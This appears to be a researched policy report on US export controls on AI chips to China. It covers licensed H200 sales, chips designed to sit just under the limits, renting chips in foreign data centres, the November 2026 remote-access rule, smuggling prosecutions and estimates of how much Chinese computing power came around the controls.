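Under case-by-case review, the government approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says have links to the Chinese military.

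The Commerce Department deliberately allowed Nvidia to export H200 chips to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, pressed staff to approve sales faster. The department says the rule governing these exports imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants.

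The 879,000 chips are a large quantity compared with what China can make. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the H200's processing power about 32% above that of Huawei's 910C. If all the chips were H200s, they would equal about 1.2 million 910Cs. IFP's estimate for everything Chinese chipmakers would produce in 2026 is equivalent to about 835,000 910Cs.

In May 2026, Reuters reported that none of the chips had been delivered, and in July Kessler told the committee that there had been "very few" deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries under Chinese import licences, in August. Each company had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China.

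By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, then said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping and had no current plans to resume. About 600,000 more H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with the reported sales, since $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sold, or the 600,000 estimate may be too high.

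The small number of deliveries is therefore weak evidence of whether the American limits work. The US government had allowed the sales, and the Chinese government blocked most of them. IFP had expected the opposite in December 2025, when it wrote that Chinese companies would have strong reasons to buy H200s in large numbers and that Beijing had not restricted them. The 3.4 million chips in the applications suggest that the companies did want them.

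Nvidia also still sells chips that comply with the general limits. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes two ways Chinese companies get Nvidia's computing power, buying these chips and renting chips abroad, and reports that both were running short in November. The Commerce Department restricted renting abroad the same month, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

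### How far behind the legal chips were

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured what each set of rules allowed by dividing the TPP of the B300, the fastest Nvidia chip in the United States in 2025, by the TPP of the fastest chip Nvidia could export.

| Rules | Fastest exportable chip | B300's lead in TPP | B300's lead with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | H800 | 3.54 times | 2.3 times |
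| Limits in force in 2025 | H20 | 23.6 times | 15 times |
| After approval of the H200 | H200 | 3.54 times | 2.3 times |

The last column uses the B300's 8-bit speed because the H20 and H200 lack special circuits for 4-bit numbers. The lead is the same in the top and bottom rows because the H800 and H200 have equal arithmetic speed. However, the H200 has faster memory and the full link speed that the H800 lacked.

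These ratios don't show how the gap changed over time, because all three compare an exportable chip with the B300 of 2025. In early 2023, the H800 had the same TPP as the best chip in the United States, so there was no gap in arithmetic speed. Under an unchanged rule, the ratio would have reached 3.54 by 2025 only if the H800 had remained the fastest exportable chip while Nvidia's other products improved. But in theory, the 2022 rule set no maximum speed for a chip with slow links, so Nvidia could have made a slow-link version of each new generation, and the gap might have stayed near zero.

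The estimates also assume that no other country sells a comparable chip. Based on IFP's comparison with the H200, Huawei's 910C has a TPP of about 12,000. The B300's is less than five times as high, so the best chip in China was much closer to the frontier than the figure of 23.6 suggests. But Huawei could make few 910Cs. IFP estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 1% to 4% of American production.

For a company that wants to train a large model, the price of computing power probably matters more than the speed of one chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300 offers roughly five times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. IFP estimates a smaller gap between the B300 and the H200, mainly because it compares them using 8-bit numbers. It calculates that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally fast cluster of B300s.

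IFP also estimated the effect on total computing power. If China received no American AI chips in 2026, legally or illegally, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced computing power as China. With unlimited H200 exports, that lead would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The low end assumes Chinese purchases far larger than any that have happened since.

### Are leaky limits worth having?

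Gupta and colleagues think hardware limits are too easy to evade to justify their drawbacks. Chinese companies obtained restricted chips anyway, by stockpiling, smuggling or renting them. Manufacturers have a strong incentive to keep designing products just under each new limit, and better software lets developers do more with those products. Lowering the limits until they covered every useful chip would also restrict gaming hardware, in a Chinese market worth about $33 billion in 2023.

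Gupta and colleagues' main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent states in its documentation that it trained the model on H20s. Gupta and colleagues also examined the training code, which used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported only since 2020, and a method of direct data exchange that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. These features ruled out gaming cards and older chips but couldn't distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100, so the identification depends on Tencent's statement.

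Hunyuan-Large compared well with the best open models of its day, including Meta's Llama 3.1, and it shows that a company can train a strong model on chips designed to fit the limits. But the limits could still have increased the number of chips Tencent needed. The model uses 52 billion parameters for each token, so if Tencent trained it on 7 trillion tokens, the run took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. At 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, that would take about 85 days on either 5,000 H20s or about 750 H100s.

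Gupta and colleagues, citing a news report, write that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. That figure is far too high for training, where the H20's peak speed is only 15% of the H100's. The techniques they credit, such as 16-bit arithmetic and dividing a model among many chips, don't close the gap, because American developers use them too, and a technique that doubles the useful output of an H20 will usually do about the same for an H100. The H20's large memory is an advantage, since a model fits on fewer chips, but Tencent would still have needed several times as many chips to finish as quickly.

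The A800 and H800 lost little in the redesign, while the RTX 4090D lost about a tenth of its speed and the H20 lost most of its value for pre-training. IFP reports that Chinese technology companies repeatedly name a shortage of AI chips as their biggest obstacle, and in late 2025 it put American AI supercomputing capacity at about five times China's. Part of that lead comes from restrictions on chipmaking equipment and from heavier American investment, so the lead doesn't measure the effect of the chip limits alone.

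Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such a lead lasts. Britain banned exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but the technology still spread to the United States and continental Europe. The researchers expect restrictions to encourage Chinese companies to develop alternatives, as DeepSeek did with its software and Huawei is trying to do with its chips. A temporary delay may still be useful to a government that believes the next few years of AI development are especially important.

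Gupta and colleagues would rather the US government identify the most dangerous uses of AI, write tests for them, and train its own models on the hardware available in China to see how well those models perform. Officials would then know more about what Chinese developers could do with their chips, but would have no way to stop them.

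## Rented computing and smuggled chips

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without any redesign, by renting them in foreign data centres or smuggling them into China. Renting was generally lawful until November 2026, when the United States began requiring licences for large rentals abroad. Smuggling was always illegal, and the best-known estimate ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips a year.

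### Why renting was not an export

Export rules traditionally apply when goods, software or technical information cross a border. A Chinese developer who rents a cluster in Malaysia sends training data and code there and receives a finished model. The chips stay in Malaysia, so their owner has exported nothing to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this view of cloud computing in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a licence.

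Distance is a small obstacle to training because the chips mostly exchange data with one another. The developer only has to deliver the training data at the start and collect the parameters at the end. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives of training data, which their company then used to train models on about 300 rented servers. If each server held eight chips, the company had about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

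A customer who rents chips has less control than one who owns them, because the provider can end the contract or a government can order it to. The United States cannot take back a chip already in China.

Critics in Washington called the gap a "cloud loophole". Concern about it helped a bill pass the House of Representatives on 12 January 2026, according to another law firm's analysis, Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled chips over the internet. Arguing for the bill, Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that under existing law BIS had "no authority to require a license" for such access.

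### Known rentals

*Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an early case in which the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia A100 chips through third parties. Later deals were much larger. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Shanghai company INF Tech would use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which an Indonesian telecoms company had bought for about $100 million. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had arranged access to many of the 15,000 Blackwell chips that the Japanese company Datasection was installing.

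Blackwell is the generation that includes the B300. If each chip has a TPP of about 36,000, counting only 8-bit arithmetic, the Indonesian cluster is equivalent to about 5,200 H100s and the full Japanese installation to about 34,000. Chinese companies could not legally have imported the chips in either one.

Journalists found these deals one at a time, and they may have missed many others. Renting needed no licence, so there are no licence records to count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips. That description fits the known deals but doesn't measure how common they are.

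### Subsidiaries outside China

A Chinese company could also set up a subsidiary abroad to buy the chips until November 2023, when the US government began requiring a licence for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore then needed a licence for a chip that a Singaporean company could buy freely.

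In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and moved the existing requirement for the most advanced chips into it. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement was suspended too. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the announcement created an opening for such sales, and that it is unclear how many chips companies exported in the following year.

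BIS denied that there had been any opening. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026), it argued that the license requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered it. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) likewise describes the requirement as fully in force throughout. On this reading, any unlicensed shipment of these chips to a Chinese subsidiary during that year was a violation.

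BIS did not try to undo those shipments. The guidance lets "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. In *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), Hogan Lovells interprets this to include data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS didn't define a bona fide operator. They add that a decision by GAO, the congressional auditor, had made it even harder to tell which rules applied, although GAO can't force BIS to enforce anything.

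The guidance covered only chips supplied to Chinese-owned companies, so a Malaysian-owned data centre could still buy H100s and rent them to a customer in Beijing.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap by regulating the supply of chips according to who will use them, without treating rental itself as an export. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives a company from China, Macau or another embargoed country access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, and BIS decides on applications case by case.

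Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold at more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", which is the sum of the chips' TPP ratings. The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers. If a Malaysian operator bought chips for local companies and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence, even if it wasn't involved in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't exempt them.

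Data centres that already served such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could still revise the rule.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows each user, don't need a licence because BIS judges that they don't pose the same security threat. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, and chips used to recommend videos can often train a language model too. An operator would therefore have to know who owns its customers and something about the work they do.

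A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are excluded if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without that licence but would still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

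| What a Chinese company does | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Imports advanced chips into China | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Buys them through a subsidiary abroad | Licence needed, though many doubted it in 2025–26 | Licence needed |
| Rents them in a foreign-owned data centre abroad | Generally no licence | Licence needed above 12,000,000 TPP |
| Rents them in the United States | Generally no licence | Apparently still none |

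The last row follows from the way BIS wrote the rule. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't apply to a chip that stays in an American data centre. The House bill would go further and regulate remote access itself.

### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. Their combined peak speed is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, they perform

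758 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24

operations in 90 days. The same calculation shows how long a cluster of this size would need for some of the training runs described earlier.

| Training run | Operations | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 19 days |
| Hunyuan-Large (estimated) | 2.2 × 10^24 | 85 days |
| A run that reaches the EU threshold | 10^25 | 13 months |
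| Grok 4 (estimated) | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years |

The threshold is therefore far below what a frontier run needs. It still allows a customer to train a model that is strong by 2024 standards, and to run many smaller jobs such as fine-tuning. A customer can also train a larger model by renting for longer. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have been 2.7 times over the limit.

The choice of chip affects how much useful work fits under the limit. The B300's 4-bit speed raises its TPP to 56,000, so only 214 fit. Together they are about a third slower at 8-bit work than the 757 H100s that fit. Choosing H200s instead of H100s would give 43% more memory bandwidth without using more of the limit. The rule covers only chips in the existing export-control categories, so H20s apparently don't count towards the total.

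### Customers with several providers

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't get around the limit by splitting one cluster between two connected buildings.

This definition depends on how the facilities are connected, not on how many of them one customer uses. A Chinese company could apparently rent 750 H100s from each of three unconnected providers and stay below the threshold at each one. It would then have 2,250 in total, nearly three times the threshold. Each provider would see only its own share and might not know about the others.

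The customer could then combine the three clusters in a single training run with a method like DiLoCo, which reduced model quality only slightly in Google's experiments. It is unclear whether exchanging parameters over the internet would make the data centres "linked". The clusters would be working together, but the customer would have connected them, perhaps without the operators' knowledge. Identity checks on customers could help if providers shared their records.

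It is also uncertain whose use counts towards each site's total. BIS's preamble refers in one place to access for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country and in another to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer separately, a data centre could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 750 H100s each. If it applies to their combined use, the same data centre would be at ten times the limit.

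Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key subjects for comments to BIS. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That could be a sensible way to comply, but it shows how a company might rearrange its network around the definition.

The Wiley alert concludes that BIS has narrowed its position on cloud computing without abandoning it. Morrison Foerster is more critical, calling BIS's statements on the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", so operators may disagree with BIS about whether they broke the law before November.

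BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). There is no evidence yet on whether Chinese companies have reduced their rentals, since existing contracts can continue until February.

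### Smuggling cases in court

Smugglers generally buy chips through a company that looks like a lawful customer, give false information about the destination, and move the chips through one or more other countries. The choice of threshold does little to prevent this, because smugglers don't need a gap in the rule and a chip that needs a licence is no harder to transport than one that doesn't.

The clearest evidence of smuggling comes from guilty pleas. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,300 chips, seven times the new rental threshold. The total includes attempted exports, so it doesn't establish how many chips reached China.

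In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people in Florida with a scheme to send chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They alleged that 400 A100s had reached China and that investigators had stopped two later shipments of newer chips. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so 400 of them total about 2 million, a sixth of the rental threshold.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would use a set of servers. The country's law minister said the servers were worth about $390 million and might contain Nvidia chips. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and the minister did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Because the charges concerned false statements to the suppliers, prosecutors could try to prove them without showing that any chips had reached China.

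Court cases are better evidence that smuggling happens than of how much there is. Investigators miss some operations, and a rise in prosecutions may reflect more smuggling or more investigators.

### How many chips

In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. Its researchers concluded that smugglers had probably brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied largely on public reports and had to make assumptions about how much smuggling went unreported, so the width of the range is more informative than the median.

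In July 2025, the Financial Times gave a narrower estimate, reporting that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. The newspaper based this on sales contracts, company filings and interviews. At an assumed price of $30,000 to $60,000 per chip, $1 billion would buy about 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 67,000 to 133,000 a year at the same rate. The annual figure is below the think tank's median but well within its range, although the two estimates cover different years and the newspaper's is a minimum.

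Even a smuggling total in the middle of the range would matter to China's supply. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, Feith (2026) cited an IFP estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States that year. With American production at 6.89 million B300 equivalents, Huawei's output would be about 69,000 to 138,000. If the smuggled chips were all H100s, 140,000 of them would equal about 61,000 B300s in 8-bit speed, nearly the low estimate of Huawei's output. If only 10,000 were smuggled, they would equal about 4,400 B300s.

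A national total also doesn't show how many large clusters the chips could form. One company with 50,000 smuggled chips in one place could train a much larger model than a hundred companies with 500 each. Breakdowns may also cost more with smuggled chips, because their owners can't openly ask the manufacturer for repairs.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's testimony

The most prominent American investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's products. US officials suspect that it passed some of the chips to China. Megaspeed told the newspaper that it complied with American export rules. In November 2026, the US government put the company on a trade blacklist, which is an administrative decision, not a court finding.

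Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to tell lawful rental from smuggling. Until November 2026, the company could generally rent chips to Chinese customers without a licence as long as the hardware stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia. Sending the same chips to China would have been illegal. Legality therefore depended mainly on where the chips were, which regulators can't determine from the chips' TPP or a list of Megaspeed's customers. They could determine it through inspections or a reliable way to check a chip's location.

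Nvidia long played down chip smuggling in public. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. Published accounts of the hearing include no estimate from Huang of how many chips were smuggled. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

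Huang testified that Nvidia had neither knowingly diverted its technology nor violated export controls, according to the Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed and its affiliates and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. But Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, which makes the lack of proof less reassuring.

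The Justice Department is also investigating. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a department official said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Senators questioned Huang's credibility, partly because he had not disclosed a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and raised the possibility of subpoenas for Nvidia's board. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the export rules, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

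## What the banking record predicts for chip rules

Bank lending moved to less regulated companies most readily under four conditions:

1. The rule imposed a real cost.
2. A close substitute lay outside the rule.
3. Switching to the substitute cost less than complying.
4. The regulator was slow to respond.

If the same conditions hold for chips, computing should move outside the rules in much the same way as banking did. Export limits meet those conditions fairly well, but safety duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act, meet them only for developers close to the threshold.

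### Export limits

A bank that has to hold more capital can still make the loan, at a slightly lower profit. In the earlier example, moving $1 billion of loans into a vehicle gained the bank about 0.2% a year. A Chinese company that can't get a licence has to do without the chip unless it gets around the rule, so it will pay far more to do that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists one batch of smuggled chips that cost $180 million from the manufacturer and $230 million in China, a markup of 28%, and another that went from about $50 million to $103 million, a markup of about 106%.

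The closest substitute is the same chip in another country. An H100 in a rented Malaysian data centre does the same work as one in Beijing, and renting it is legal and doesn't require a new factory. Nvidia's redesigned chips were close substitutes for particular uses, the H800 for training and the H20 for generating text. Chinese chips are poorer substitutes. Epoch AI puts Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, at about half the speed of an H100, and switching to it also means giving up Nvidia's software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

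The US government was also slow, taking a year to close the gap in its 2022 rule. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in that time. Together these chips have about as much computing power as 155,000 H100s, a third of the AI computing power China has legally bought from American companies. Renting chips abroad stayed generally lawful for four years after the first controls.

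### Safety duties at home

A developer whose model is above the EU threshold has to test it, report on it and protect it, but can still train and sell it. Suppose this costs $1 million a year. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could avoid the duties by making the run a sixth smaller. This would lower a score of 50% on the MMLU-Pro exam to about 49%, on the trend for larger models described earlier, so the developer might well do it. A developer planning a run the size of Grok 4's would have to cut it fifty-fold, and the score would fall to about 32%, which no leading company would accept to save $1 million.

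An AI developer can't avoid the AI Act by moving its training run to another country, because the Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market. A foreign bank could avoid British capital rules and still lend in London, but an AI developer would have to give up its European customers to avoid the Act.

If AI developers respond as banks did, some will keep their models just below 10^25 operations and choose accounting methods that lower a model's total, but the largest developers will not move out of the rules' reach. Companies near the threshold may also find it cheaper to lobby for a higher one, as France and Germany have done for their own companies.

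### How chips differ from credit

Leakage should be smaller for AI chips than in banking, at least for several years, because a new supply of chips is harder to create. A bank can create a vehicle by signing contracts, and the vehicle can lend as soon as investors fund it. New chip supply needs factories, specialised machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

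However, the incentive to get around export rules is stronger than for bank rules, because export rules refuse access while bank rules mostly make it more expensive. The high prices of smuggled chips suggest that some buyers will accept costs and legal risks that few bank customers would consider.

State support also increases leakage. The Chinese government can subsidise Chinese chips and tell companies to buy them even when Nvidia's are better. The Institute for Security and Technology cites reports that Beijing has allowed some imports only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips, in a "70:30" ratio. This complicates the comparison with banking, because a company may switch to Huawei on its own government's orders rather than because of an American rule.

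Large training runs lose efficiency on poor substitute chips, which limits how much training moves outside the rules but has much less effect on inference (running finished models). TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train on them. Training therefore resembles the credit lines that stayed with banks, while inference resembles the term loans that moved elsewhere.

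In the last stage of Goodhart's argument, a panic sends money back to the banks. The chip market has no equivalent of this panic, because a Huawei chip doesn't become less useful when other buyers give up theirs.

### Six predictions for export limits

| Prediction | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Products bunch just below the line | Borne out | The L2, L20 and H20 were all within 4% of the TPP limit for their size |
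| Designs improve on unmeasured quantities | Borne out | The H20 had faster memory than the H100 and full-speed links |
| Use shifts from owning to renting | Borne out | Chinese companies arranged to use Blackwell chips that they couldn't import |
| Activity moves to affiliates | Partly borne out | Foreign subsidiaries could buy chips until November 2023, but no figures show how many they bought |
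| Activity moves to other countries | Borne out | Data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan serve Chinese customers |
| Leakage is partial | Partly borne out | China replaced some of the lost computing power, but estimates of the share vary widely |

This is a weaker success than it looks. The same few deals support the predictions about renting and about other countries, so those predictions aren't independent. The events were also known before anyone drew up the list, so a good fit was easier to achieve than it would be with a real forecast.

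Some renting would have happened without export limits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. The deals to rent Blackwell chips are better evidence of the limits' effect than the total amount of renting, because the customers had no legal way to import those chips.

For safety duties, all six predictions are untested, because enforcement is new and developers rarely publish the figures that would reveal bunching.

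### How much of the effect leaked away

ChinaTalk's estimate divides China's computing power by source. It counts in H100 equivalents, which are a chip's 8-bit speed divided by the H100's.

| Source | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from American companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
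| Chips rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Calculating leakage also requires a guess at what China would have bought without the limits. ChinaTalk cites a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents. IFP puts Nvidia's share of American production at about 60%, and China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls at 26%. If China had kept that share, it would have bought about 3.1 million H100 equivalents from Nvidia. It legally bought 460,000 from American companies, so the limits reduced its legal purchases by roughly 2.7 million.

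Smuggled chips alone replaced about 17% of this loss. Adding rented chips raises the figure to about 56%, and adding Chinese-made chips raises it to about 90%. The 90% figure is certainly too high, because Chinese companies would have made and rented some chips anyway. Using the top of ChinaTalk's range for rentals, the total would exceed 100%. Leakage is probably well above 17%, but the data don't support a precise figure.

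How much the chip limits hindered China also depends on what one measures. The 1.5 million H20s that China bought equal only about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. Generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so the limits in force until April 2025 may have hindered China very little in that task.

A second ChinaTalk article started from the demand for Chinese AI services and also reached 2.8 million H100 equivalents. It estimated that Chinese companies need at least 558,000 and assumed that they use 20% of their total capacity. Assuming 40% instead would give a total of 1.4 million, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

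### The gap between the United States and China

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled or rented chips. This lead of about three to one understates the gap in computing power because American companies have faster chips. CSIS may also have overcounted China's chips, since it includes 790,000 A800s and H800s, more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate.

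Later figures show a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, which gives the United States a lead of about seven to one. If Chinese companies also use a million H100 equivalents abroad, as ChinaTalk estimates, the lead in computing power available to each country's companies is closer to five to one.

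IFP modelled how the gap in newly produced chips would change in 2026 under different policies. It assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000, and that American buyers would get three-quarters of the chips that didn't go to China. "Fixed supply" means that each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other customers.

| Policy | China's share of planned output | US lead, expandable supply | US lead, fixed supply |
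|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | None | 31 times | 31 times |
| No exports, some smuggling | 4% of all American chips | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| Cautious sales of the B30A | 26% of Nvidia's chips | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Larger sales of the B30A | 45% of Nvidia's chips | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Large sales by all American chipmakers | 45% of all American chips | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

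Smuggling only 4% of American chips cuts the lead by almost two-thirds, because the lead is a ratio and China's own production is so small. American buyers lose almost nothing. The 4% comes from the think-tank estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, so it is also very uncertain.

Forecasts for both countries have risen since IFP's study. In September 2026, Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce 880,000 H100 equivalents that year and Nvidia 23 million. IFP assumed that other Chinese designers would add half as much as Huawei, and that Nvidia would make 63% of American output. Under those assumptions, the newer forecasts reduce the American lead without exports or smuggling from 31 to one to about 21 to one. Adding 480,000 smuggled H100 equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, lowers it to about 15 to one. Neither new figure includes rented chips or the licensed H200s.

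National totals may not be the best measure. CSIS argues that China doesn't need to match the United States overall if it can concentrate enough chips for one company to train a frontier model. It thought China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, with about 100,000 chips.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that China can reach the frontier of 2025 by concentrating its chips, but cannot keep up as the frontier advances. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by TikTok's owner ByteDance, holds Huawei chips equal to 123,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, which may be optimistic for Huawei's software, that site could repeat the training run for Grok 4 in about four months. *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Horinger at 81,000 H100 equivalents, which according to Epoch AI is only 7% of the capacity of the world's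 largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore has over a million H100 equivalents and could repeat the Grok 4 run in under two weeks.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware limits alone will largely fail, because developers such as DeepSeek can improve their models with better algorithms and memory management. It accepts that the limits reduce Chinese companies' computing power. American developers can use better algorithms too, so the argument is stronger against trying to deny China a particular capability than against trying to keep it behind the United States.

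### Do the limits help China's chip industry?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, disagree about whether to sell chips to China. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang thinks restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. Amodei thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

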